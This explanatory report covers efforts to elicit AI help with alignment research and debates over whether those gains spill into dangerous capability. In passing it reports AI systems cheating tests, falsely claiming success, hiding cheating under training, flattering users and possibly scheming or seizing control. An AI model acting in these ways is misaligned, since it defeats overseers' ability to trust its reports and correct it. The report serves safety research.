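# Scaffolds and fine-tuning that target alignment research: what they add and whether the gains spread

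## What targeted elicitation is and how spillover can be measured

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Elicitation means getting an AI model to show more of the ability it already has, by prompting it well, building software around it or giving it a little further training. Targeted elicitation applies these methods to alignment research and aims to leave the model's other abilities roughly unchanged.

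The aim may fail because practice at finding hidden flaws in other AI models could also make a model better at finding flaws in a bank's servers. Spillover is any gain in general or hazardous capability caused by an effort aimed at alignment research. Hazardous capability here means ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, advanced hacking or AI development without supervision.

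### The work, and why people want AI help with it

Much of an alignment researcher's day looks like software engineering. The researcher writes code that trains or prompts a model in an unusual way, runs it many times, reads the transcripts and argues with colleagues about what the results mean. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this empirical alignment research. In one of his examples, Baker and colleagues trained a model against the bad intentions visible in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it.

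Auditing is a branch of the same empirical work. An auditor examines a finished model for problems by questioning it or inspecting its internals. Carlsmith cites Marks and colleagues, who examined whether different auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models.

In conceptual work, researchers criticise safety proposals that nobody can test yet, describe ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, and assemble arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. This work does not end in an experiment, so the main way to check it is to think about it more. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of settling such questions in fields like philosophy and futurism. He is more hopeful about automating empirical work, because experiments can expose bad ideas, run at computer speed, and often need less computing power than experiments on raising capability.

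The case for AI help is mostly about time. Once AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, capability could advance very fast, while safety research would still depend on a small number of humans working slowly. Carlsmith wants to reach what Jan Leike in 2022 called an alignment MVP ("minimum viable product"), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He expects that any system able to escape human control could also do research at that level, so somebody would probably have a capable enough assistant for some period before a disaster, but might fail to get the work out of it. Alignment is a young field with few examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback, and models do better at tasks when somebody has built the right software, interfaces and training for them. Targeted elicitation is an attempt to fix these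 shortages early.

### Three levers

A developer who wants a better alignment assistant without waiting for a better general model can pull on domain data, tools or workflows.

Domain data means alignment papers, code, experiment records and expert comments. The developer can keep this material outside the model and have a search program paste the relevant passages into each prompt, which is called retrieval. Or the developer can fine-tune the model on it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses.

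Tools are programs the model can call, such as one that reads another model's internal activity or one that launches a training run and returns the results. A workflow sets the order of the steps and assigns each one. One copy of the model might propose experiments, another criticise the proposals and a third write the code, with all three sharing a notebook. Prompts, tools, memory and workflow together make up a scaffold, the software that lets a model work as an agent. Automated alignment researchers are agents that propose, run and revise alignment experiments with little human direction, and they depend on such scaffolds.

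Of these methods, only training changes the model's weights. Retrieval, tools and workflows leave the model unchanged, although a developer can also train a model to use a given tool well, in which case part of the gain is in the weights. Gains from a scaffold are easier to contain because a company can switch the scaffold off or keep it on its own servers, whereas a gain in the weights is present wherever the model is used, including by people who want something quite different from it.

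How much training still counts as elicitation is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that if a different prompt or quite a small amount of training produces the performance, the model was already capable of it, though he grants that the line blurs. Long training on a large body of alignment work goes beyond elicitation by this rule, but people attempt it for the same purpose and it raises the same worry.

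### Four routes of spillover

Gains can spread through transfer, in which fine-tuning on one task improves others that draw on the same skill. For example, a model that has learned to debug alignment experiments has probably learned something about debugging in general. Transfer requires a change in the model's weights.

A scaffold can be redirected to another goal without any change to the model. If it can plan an experiment, run it, read the result and try again, a user may need to rewrite only the instructions and the scoring rule to make it work on making models more capable. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, calls the ability to do AI research and development the most worrying capability, and proposes restricting large training runs that aim to automate machine-learning research. This concern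 is relevant to alignment scaffolds because an assistant for empirical alignment research does a good deal of machine-learning research.

Other people can copy a technique once they know it works, and they may apply it to a stronger model or leave out the precautions. The Forethought note raises a related danger for any policy that permits some capabilities and forbids others, because third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one.

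Alignment research deals with human psychology, game theory, computer security and the ways an AI system might evade its overseers. Carlsmith considers whether work on these topics makes alignment assistants especially dangerous. He replies that ordinary training on internet text already exposes frontier models to them, and he accepts the extra risk. This reply addresses exposure better than practice, because reading about how to defeat a monitor is different from doing it over thousands of training episodes. Training material can also change how a model tends to behave, regardless of the skills it teaches. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on insecure code became notably misaligned, which a test of skill alone could miss.

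### An invented example

A small model with made-up numbers shows what is at stake. Let *g* stand for a system's general capability and *s* for the extra ability at alignment research that a targeted effort adds. Let *k* be the spillover ratio, the gain in hazardous capability for each unit of gain in alignment usefulness. Then:

usefulness = *g* + *s*

danger = *g* + *k*·*s*

Suppose a system becomes useful for alignment research when its usefulness reaches 10, and too dangerous to use when its danger reaches 14. With no targeted effort, systems are both useful and safe while *g* is between 10 and 14, a range 4 wide. Now suppose a targeted effort adds *s* = 2.

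| Invented case | Useful from *g* = | Too dangerous from *g* = | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No targeted effort | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| *s* = 2, *k* = 0.25 | 8 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| *s* = 2, *k* = 1 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| *s* = 2, *k* = 1.5 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The general formula follows by subtracting the start of the range from its end:

width = (14 − *k*·*s*) − (10 − *s*) = 4 + (1 − *k*)·*s*

The effort widens the range if *k* is below 1 and narrows it if *k* is above 1. The size of *s* multiplies the effect in either direction, so with a *k* of 1.5, a very successful effort does more harm than a feeble one. If *s* is 2 and *k* reaches 3, the range disappears.

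At *k* = 1 the range is as wide as before but starts earlier. This could still be worthwhile if early alignment results make later systems safer, but it also brings the danger forward, leaving less time for legislators and security teams. Any *k* above zero brings the danger forward a little, even in the favourable case, where the upper limit falls from 14 to 13.5. So someone who cares mainly about when dangerous systems arrive will dislike efforts that someone who cares about the width of the range would fund. People also disagree about whether developers can keep *k* low.

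The model leaves out a lot. Real thresholds are gradual, because a system helps with coding long before it helps with conceptual work, and its danger depends on who has access to it and what safeguards are in place. Skills also do not simply add up. A scaffold may do nothing for a weak system and a great deal for a strong one, so *s* and *k* can both change as *g* rises. A single number for danger also combines hacking and biology, which may respond quite differently to the same training.

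### Putting numbers on *g*

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one attempt to measure general capability on a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The underlying method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

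expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from a large table of results, and a model's ECI is its estimated *C*.

ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days. If the invented example were measured in ECI points, a range of 4 points would last about 104 days at that pace, and a range of 5.5 points about 143 days.

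The data give some support for splitting ability into a general part and a special part, as the example does. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, so a model that ranks high on one usually ranks high on the others. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks the scores down statistically and reports one general component that accounts for about half of the variance. A much smaller component, of borderline significance, was associated with strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

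The same post offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them together because developers pay to improve them all. The post treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

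In a fully deep world, targeted elicitation for alignment research would also raise a model's hazardous abilities, and *k* would be near 1. In a contingent world, *k* could be low but would not have to be, since auditing a model and breaking into a computer may well depend on the same separate ability. Correlations between finished models cannot settle how far the gains from targeting one skill spread, because the companies that built those models were improving many skills at once. Measuring that requires an experiment that targets one skill and tests the others.

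### A before-and-after test

To measure spillover, testers score the same model on alignment, general and hazardous tasks before and after the targeted effort. Dividing the gain on hazardous tasks by the gain on alignment tasks gives an estimate of *k*. The general tasks help to show whether the effort improved a particular skill or improved the model overall.

This measurement can go wrong in several ways. The alignment tasks have to include benchmarks held out of training, or the gain may be memorisation. The "before" model needs the same computing budget and a competent general-purpose scaffold; otherwise the alignment gain will look too large and *k* too small. For a scaffold, the testers have to rewrite its goal and run it on the hazardous tasks, because a test that keeps the alignment goal would not show whether the scaffold can be redirected. A model that refuses hazardous requests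 will score low whatever its ability, so the testers need a version that does not refuse.

Gains on different benchmarks also need a common unit. Ten percentage points on an easy alignment benchmark is not the same gain as ten on a hard hacking benchmark, so the ratio of the two means little. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* suggests a way to put gains on a common scale. It holds the estimated difficulty and slope of each benchmark fixed and re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks of one domain only, such as mathematics or software engineering. Each domain score uses the same two anchor models, so 20 points always equals the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in that domain. If an alignment score were built in the same way, a *k* of 0.25 would mean that the effort moved the model a quarter as far in the hazardous domain as in alignment, relative to the distance between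 the two anchor models in each.

The Cyber ECI is such a score for hacking. It adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because the general index contains almost none. Epoch AI used an earlier set of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build working attacks, to check whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview marked a jump in cyber ability. A before-and-after test could check for a similar jump from fine-tuning or a new scaffold. Measuring gains in biological weapons and unsupervised AI development would require other tests.

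The general index has weaknesses as a check on specialists. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own domain, so a low ECI does not prove that a specialist is harmless. Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates the score. Small spillovers are also hard to detect. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, so a one-point spillover could go unnoticed. Running identical benchmarks before and after would remove some of that noise, and it would help further to choose benchmarks where scores rise steeply with ability near the model's own level. The slopes that Epoch AI reports imply that one extra ECI point near a benchmark's midpoint raises the expected score by about five percentage points on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and by about two on the machine-learning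 test WeirdML.

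## The arguments for and against targeting alignment skills

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed an early version of targeted elicitation in 2024. Language models helped him with programming because he could keep pointing out faults until the code worked. When he discussed his own research with them, he got almost nothing he could use. Their replies agreed with and summarised whatever he wrote, and their structured arguments were usually wrong. He found the contrast puzzling, since both tasks involve turning an informal description into something formal, such as a program or a set of axioms.

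Demski concluded that developers should make their models more useful for safety research than for capability research, as a safety precaution. His main suggestion was to train models on feedback from safety researchers. A thumbs-up button conveys too little information, so researchers would correct specific outputs, such as a list of invented references, and the model would retain the corrections. He wanted to pair the researchers with engineers who would build tools for giving this feedback. The researchers would have to bring their own safety work, because the project might otherwise speed up only its own research on using AI for alignment research.

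Demski expected fairly narrow gains, because the feedback would come from one kind of user. A further idea was to connect models to proof assistants, which mechanically check every step of a mathematical proof. A model would learn when to translate a user's argument into a formal language that the proof assistant could check. Demski conceded that this would improve capabilities more generally. He also accepted that other people could use better feedback tools to train models for any field.

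The evidence behind the proposal was thin. Demski reported impressions, mostly of versions of Claude older than Claude 3, and ran no systematic comparison. His complaint covered only mathematical and philosophical safety work, and one reader pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on fairly normal machine learning and mathematics. Another reader worried that an assistant that helps everyone equally would do harm if more people work on capability than on safety. Demski agreed, which is why he wanted the help to favour safety researchers. Some of what they could teach a model is specific to their field, such as which papers exist on an obscure topic. But empty agreement and shaky logic spoil a model's work on any hard subject, and fixing them would help someone planning a data centre as much as someone studying agents.

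### Bringing the handover forward

Demski wanted a collaborator and disliked the goal of automating the researcher. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny expect automation to come anyway. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), they consider a developer who is short of time and must let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside threats and choosing strategy. They call this deference. They would prefer to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required and not qualitatively more capable than top human experts. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, meaning to behave well under observation while covertly pursuing their own aims.

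Their case for targeting follows from that preference. They want AI to become able to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches more dangerous milestones. If a model lacks one skill that safety work needs, the developer has to wait for a generally stronger model that has it. The stronger model will probably also be better at long reasoning that nobody can read, which makes hidden misalignment more likely. Supplying the missing skill directly lets the developer stop at the weaker model and gives that model more time to work before outside dangers arrive. Greenblatt and Stastny also say that AI could seize control before it was able to do all of the safety work, though they consider this unlikely.

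Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind a system that can already do AI research and development, because companies have strong reasons to train that ability. They would add skills that companies tend to neglect under commercial pressure: reasoning through messy conceptual problems, foreseeing safety problems, making strategic decisions where feedback is poor, and holding well-calibrated beliefs. They think a reasonable target is the level of top human experts in safety research, though the system can be weaker at some parts of the job if its strengths make up for them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) has since described benchmarks for conceptual reasoning.

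They would build these skills with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. Some tasks that require judgement can still be scored, such as forecasting, or games in which the player is unsure how the game's world works. Where there is no cheap way to score a task, they would pay people to grade it, and if necessary recruit experts at the last minute to produce data. They would also test which training tasks improve a given skill, then train on more of those. Another option is to push one narrow skill extremely far, for example by making a model superb at proofs in the branch of mathematics that a formal safety project needs. Some other skill would soon limit progress, but the project could still move faster.

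Testing the result is harder. Greenblatt and Stastny would set the model problems in fields that humans can judge, such as string theory, after removing the known answers from the training data. They would also give it real safety work in small portions. They also suggest having a model reproduce unpublished findings of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that do conceptual research on AI risk. By varying the quality of supervision during training, they hope to learn how performance changes as tasks become harder to check. Long trials are feasible, and could leave only a fivefold gap in duration between the trial and the real job. The main obstacle is that in some fields checking work takes about as long as doing it, so humans may need years to check a project that represents several years of work.

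They do not claim that the gains would be limited to safety. They would like to avoid bringing the dangerous milestones forward, but accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. They are much less keen on making AI systems more useful across the board, which would clearly speed up AI progress, and would consider it only at a late stage if no good alternative remained.

Their own method makes this distinction hard to maintain. It searches for training tasks that improve other skills, which works best if skills transfer widely. They expect substantial transfer in any model capable enough for humans to defer to, so gains from safety work could also transfer to capability research.

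A later reconstruction of their argument as a diagram shows which quantities it depends on. In its scenario, a responsible company has a rival that is three months from a runaway stage of AI improving itself. The company needs 25 to 125 years' worth of conceptual work before then, which requires a speed-up of 100 to 500 times. The reconstruction assumes that AI systems think 50 times faster than people and gain another factor of 3 by working round the clock. Replacing 1,000 humans with 100,000 AI workers contributes a factor of only 10 to 20. Together, these factors give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times, which is more than enough, but humans cannot check the work that fast. Better methods of oversight might permit a tenfold speed-up but probably not a hundredfold one, so the company has to stop checking most of the work and rely on having picked a system that is not scheming.

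In this picture, a one-off boost to conceptual reasoning can help the company's AI do more to counter outside threats if the company changes nothing else. The company can also use the boost to reach the same conceptual level with a smaller model, which lowers the risk of scheming and leaves more time for testing. But a company that trains until a fixed date will add the boost to a model of the same size, which may make a scheming model better at scheming. A company that never hands over gains little, because human checkers remain the bottleneck. Better strategic reasoning would also help a chief executive or government planning to seize power. One reader pointed out that an AI might have goals that conflict with human ones without having worked this out, and that stronger conceptual reasoning could lead it to recognize the conflict.

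Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk, wants AIs to have more strategic competence for a different reason. A competent enough AI might conclude that it is not good enough at alignment or philosophy for rapid self-improvement to be safe, and might help people arrange a pause. Dai wants this only for aligned AIs, because a misaligned one would use better strategy to take over. His plan also depends on powerful people listening. The AI companies have the most computing power and the best models, so they could use the same strategic skill to lobby against a pause.

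### Shared bottlenecks

A critic of these proposals argued in July 2026 that AI faces largely the same obstacles in alignment research as in AI development. In both fields, models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and become unreliable when no correct answer is available to check against. Reducing these weaknesses would therefore probably speed up AI development in general.

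The critic considers elicitation risky too, even when nobody retrains the model. The prompt "let's think step by step" looked like a modest way to get more careful answers, but it helped with many kinds of task and encouraged the development of models trained to reason at length. Training on logic puzzles has similarly improved models' mathematics. The step-by-step prompt is a real precedent but an unusually successful one, and prompts that helped with only one subject would have attracted much less attention. It also contained nothing specific to a field, so it is weak evidence about techniques built from alignment papers or the comments of alignment experts.

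The critic concedes that philosophical skill is probably quite useful for alignment and less useful for AI development, but doubts that anybody can train it without improving messy conceptual reasoning in general. The critic would reconsider if shown examples of narrow gains in language models where there was no broader mechanism that other fields could use.

One of the test's two parts is much easier to pass than the other. Researchers can show that a model improved at alignment tasks while its other scores stayed flat. It is nearly impossible to show that nobody could adapt the method to another field, since even an ordinary method, such as collecting expert comments and fine-tuning on them, works for any field with experts. When capability researchers already use a method, it makes more sense to ask whether the alignment project gave them anything new.

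Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has defended safety research against a similar charge. In a passage that *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes, he estimates that incidental capability progress from safety research is a small part of total progress, and that others would have developed this kind of training anyway. The article calls this a dangerous line of argument, because machine learning is not an efficient market in which somebody has already found every good idea. The July critic also points out that supporters of targeting often describe conceptual reasoning as a neglected area where progress is easy. The critic finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that companies have already found all the easy improvements, unless supporters deny that conceptual reasoning helps capability research at all.

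Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long made the stronger claim that an AI that can do really useful alignment work needs general cognition that is already dangerous. On this view, a system must understand unfamiliar subjects and plan toward difficult goals to find a new solution to alignment, and those abilities would serve many other ends. In the invented example of usefulness and danger thresholds, the system would become dangerous before it became useful, and no realistic targeted effort would create a range where it was useful but not yet dangerous. The view is more plausible for inventing new theory than for running experiments, some of which AI agents can already run. An assistant that helps only with experiments would still be worth having, though it would not settle the questions that Greenblatt and Stastny want to hand over.

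Greenblatt and Stastny raise a related doubt about their own plan. Safety work includes subjects with very little data, so it might require an AI that learns from few examples as efficiently as a top human expert. Such an AI could train on far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, and might soon become vastly superhuman. They guess that deference does not need this efficiency, because AI systems have other advantages, but they are not confident. If it does, they find deference substantially less attractive.

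### Whether slop is a separate defect

Demski returned to the question in an argument about "slop", by which he meant output that looks right but is wrong. He built on a scenario from John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, in which a company asks an early but powerful AI how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI proposes a plausible solution that does not work. The company's researchers cannot tell that it is wrong, so they adopt it and scale up, and by the time anyone notices the mistake it is too late.

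To prevent this, Demski wanted models that apply their knowledge consistently across contexts, recognise its limits, and correct their errors instead of defending them. He expected such work to advance capability as well. In *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies* he wrote that the dual-use idea was "very much what I had in mind". He thought the work might still be worthwhile, because the leading companies were advancing rapidly anyway and would make fewer mistakes with less sloppy tools.

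Steve Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, disputed the distinction. If an AI produces slop, he asked, why would its ideas for improving itself be better than its ideas for safety? In *All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies*, the pseudonymous commenter Towards_Keeperhood answered that sloppy work can speed up capability much more easily than it can produce good alignment ideas. Byrnes replied that he saw no difference between AIs that produce slop and weak AIs, so to him, asking for less slop amounts to asking for a more powerful model.

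Byrnes thinks the main thing current AI lacks to become dangerous superintelligence is the ability to form a coherent and correct understanding of any complex subject. In his view, a cure for slop would supply that ability, so each day of progress on abilities that help safety would also be a day of progress on dangerous ones. A participant defending Demski's position suggested a better rate of three days of progress on helpful abilities for each day on dangerous ones. These rates loosely correspond to a spillover ratio *k* of 1 for Byrnes and about one third for the defender. Nobody in the exchange had measured *k*.

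Demski replied that an AI may perform very well on every task that people can easily test and then fail badly on slightly different ones. Users who see only the successes will trust it too far. Developers can quickly test whether a proposed change improves a model in the short term, and throw out the bad ideas, but they cannot quickly test its long-term effects. A sloppy AI might therefore help build a stronger successor while giving bad advice about whether that successor is safe. Demski granted that making the drop in ability more gradual would probably also make ability grow a lot faster.

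Each of them seems right about a different remedy for slop. Training on human approval rewards convincing answers whether or not they are correct, so two equally capable models could differ in how often they confidently present a false proof. Getting a model to admit that it has no proof need not make it much more capable, whereas getting it to produce a correct proof does. Training for the admission therefore probably has less spillover, but it helps only if companies act on what the model admits. Byrnes expects people to build superintelligence whether the AI gives them a bad answer or no answer.

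*Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, a personal blog post, takes a middle position. It accepts that reasoning helps both safety researchers and misaligned AI and will keep improving, so it recommends looking for qualities of reasoning that favour safe over unsafe superintelligence. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge is a reasonable candidate, but drawing correct conclusions about unfamiliar subjects looks much harder to reserve for safety.

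### The cost in time

*A note about differential technological development* uses invented numbers to show that when spillover brings dangerous systems forward, the alignment work that suffers is the work that can't be sped up by adding people. Suppose that aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people are hired. A project could therefore produce a lot of useful alignment work and still do harm overall by bringing dangerous AI closer.

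A reader of the note added that such research has not yet helped alignment in most of the ways it might. People can argue for almost any conclusion about whether it does more good than harm, and they will want to conclude that their own work does.

The calculation assumes that humans do the slow work. At the 50-fold speed that Greenblatt and Stastny imagine, 25 years of thinking would take six months, so a system that could do the research might make up for the time lost by building it. Other work is harder to speed up. The July critic mentions campaigning for a pause, raising money for a promising alignment technique and developing technology to verify how other people use computing power.

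Byrnes has a related objection to improving reasoning early. Better reasoning will have to arrive on the way to superintelligence, and getting it sooner gives researchers more time to use it only if something else then delays the last step. A shortage of computing power could cause such a delay, but Byrnes believes that more than enough already exists. If he is right, improving reasoning early makes superintelligence arrive earlier by the same amount, and safety researchers get no extra time to use the better tools.

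### Trust and unseen errors

Even if nothing spilled over, the July critic would still doubt that targeted elicitation is the best use of effort, because handing over alignment research requires an AI that is trustworthy as well as skilled. Current models can flatter their users, give dishonest answers and depart from their developers' guidelines. The critic expects models to become skilled as they get larger or as companies deliberately train them, but they may not become trustworthy the same way. Direct work on alignment, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, might therefore do as much for a handover with fewer side effects. The critic holds this view tentatively and does not claim to know that targeted elicitation is harmful on balance.

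Greenblatt and Stastny mostly leave scheming for other work to solve, so their case for targeting depends on that work succeeding. They think somewhat more of the risk on the default path comes from systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, they expect scheming to account for most of the remaining risk. Their remedy may therefore be most valuable to careless developers, who are also the least likely to stop at a weaker model and hand over early.

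Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI systems could mislead everyone even without scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, but others are hard because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these hard-to-supervise tasks, because nobody can safely release a powerful AI just to see whether it does something terrible. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

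They must also combine those results into an overall estimate of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that a new model is scheming starts at 50%, and that ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. If all ten share one assumption so completely that they amount to a single result, the probability is still 1 in 3. The overall estimate could therefore be badly wrong even if every paper were sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow when copies of the same AI write the papers, because the copies share weights and training data.

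A natural response is to train AI on alignment tasks that researchers can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the gradable substitute is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An AI trained on the substitute might learn a lot about honesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it may only learn to predict bad tests, and researchers who cannot grade the experiments it designs will not find out.

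Gradable alignment tasks are the ones most like capability research, where a researcher can change the training, run a benchmark and try again. Training a model on them could therefore improve its general research ability while doing little for the judgements that a safety assessment depends on.

Bowkis and colleagues also explain why errors might escape notice. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Reviewers may hurry because AI agents produce so much research.

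The paper cites developers' reports of trouble on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 by default tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and the paper acknowledges that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. It argues that errors will become harder to catch in AI research than in human research. The mechanisms it gives are plausible, but nobody has yet measured the difference in alignment work.

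Scalable oversight aims to help people supervise work they could not otherwise check. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue and a human decides a single disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods still leave humans with difficult judgements and provide no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another. They therefore want experiments in which the truth is already known. For example, an AI could continue a research project that finished after its training data ended, or non-experts could use AI help on problems that an expert can grade. They agree with Greenblatt and Stastny that AI systems must become reliable at tasks that are hard to check, but are more worried that a failure to achieve this would look like success.

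### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments or experience could help to answer:

- Does training on alignment material, or on philosophy, leave other abilities roughly where they were? Byrnes expects the helpful and dangerous abilities to rise together, while Demski and the Redwood authors hope for a better ratio.
- Could a capability researcher take the same data recipe or scaffold, change the goal, and get a gain that ordinary methods would not provide? A narrow result in the original model would not rule this out.
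- Do gains on gradable alignment tasks carry over to tasks that only experts can judge, or that nobody could judge at the time? Finished research that the model has never seen offers one way to check.
- Among models of similar general capability, does the rate of convincing false answers vary much? Large differences would support Demski's claim that slop is partly a separate defect.
- Can an AI do conceptual safety work at expert level without also learning from small amounts of data as efficiently as an expert? If it cannot, the system may already be close to the dangerous level that Yudkowsky describes.
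- As models improve, do people run short of research skill or of grounds for trust? Greater skill adds little if nobody can safely rely on the results.
- Would a company with a better alignment assistant train a smaller model and spend the time it saved on testing? Its behaviour under competition will be better evidence than its stated plans.

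## Experiments with scaffolds for automated alignment researchers

In 2026, members of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pairs outside researchers with staff at the AI company Anthropic, built three systems in which AI agents run alignment experiments with little human help. In each system, the agents train and test a separate, usually much smaller target model. Nobody retrained the agents, so any advantage they had over the bare model in alignment research had to come from the scaffold.

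The systems differ in how much the scaffold constrains the work. A3, from March, fixes the order of the steps in advance. The April system lets its agents work in any order. The August system lets agents choose training methods, but they have to write up each method before they can test it.

### A3's fixed pipeline

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a pipeline that repairs one safety failure at a time. It starts from a single example of bad behaviour, such as a conversation in which the target model dropped a correct answer because the user objected. A data-generation agent and a fine-tuning agent then carry out the repair, working from a shared experiment log.

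The data-generation agent first writes down why the example might have worked, then uses this to form a hypothesis about which category of queries should cause the same failure. It forms new hypotheses by changing at most two things about an old one, and for each it writes 20 harmful queries and 20 harmless ones that look similar. The log records how often the target model fails on the harmful queries and how often it is needlessly defensive on the harmless ones, and the agent checks these rates before proposing more hypotheses. In the experiments, it ran ten rounds of five or six hypotheses, or roughly 1,000 to 1,200 queries of each kind.

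A3 uses 70% of the hypotheses for training and 20% for validation. It holds out the remaining 10%, chosen to differ clearly from the others, to test whether the repair generalizes to unfamiliar queries.

The fine-tuning agent trains a small add-on to the target model's weights. The training mixture contains harmful queries with good answers, harmless queries, and ordinary training data that keeps the model from forgetting other things. The agent makes 30 attempts, reading the results after each one and adjusting the mixture, the learning rate and other settings. Zhang and colleagues wanted a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, with as few needless refusals as possible.

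On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the repairs carried over to benchmarks built by other researchers. The score on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. A score for political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, barely changed (52.9% to 52.4%). Fine-tuning also worked much better than putting examples in the prompt. On unfamiliar sycophancy queries, the fine-tuned model failed 5.3% of the time, compared with 35% for the original model with 20 examples in its prompt.

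Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair. When Zhang and colleagues reused hand-picked settings from Qwen, Llama's MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by using ordinary data for 85% of the training, but the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over two points. The agent was good at finding settings that did no damage, but it could not try a different kind of training because the pipeline allowed it to choose only data and settings.

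### A problem with an automatic score

The April system addressed how to supervise AI work that people cannot fully judge, a problem with more room for invention. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) proposed a version of this problem that researchers can study now. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, often wrongly. A larger model then learns from those labels, and the researchers hope it will outperform the small one.

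*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels and measure its performance (weak). They fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels and measure that (weak-to-strong). Finally they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which shows how well it could have done with a perfect teacher (strong ceiling). The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is:

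PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than the weak model scores below 0. The accuracy gain from a given rise in PGR depends on the size of the gap. With this invented gap of 20 points, a rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise accuracy from 64.6% to 79.4%.

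Burns and colleagues often recovered more than half the gap on standard language tasks when the student was large. Their results were poor when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, which is the kind of task the April agents worked on.

### Nine agents and a forum

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent had its own isolated computer, code for training models, and working versions of earlier methods. The agents could post findings to a forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a remote server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. Each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools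 that inspect a model's internals.

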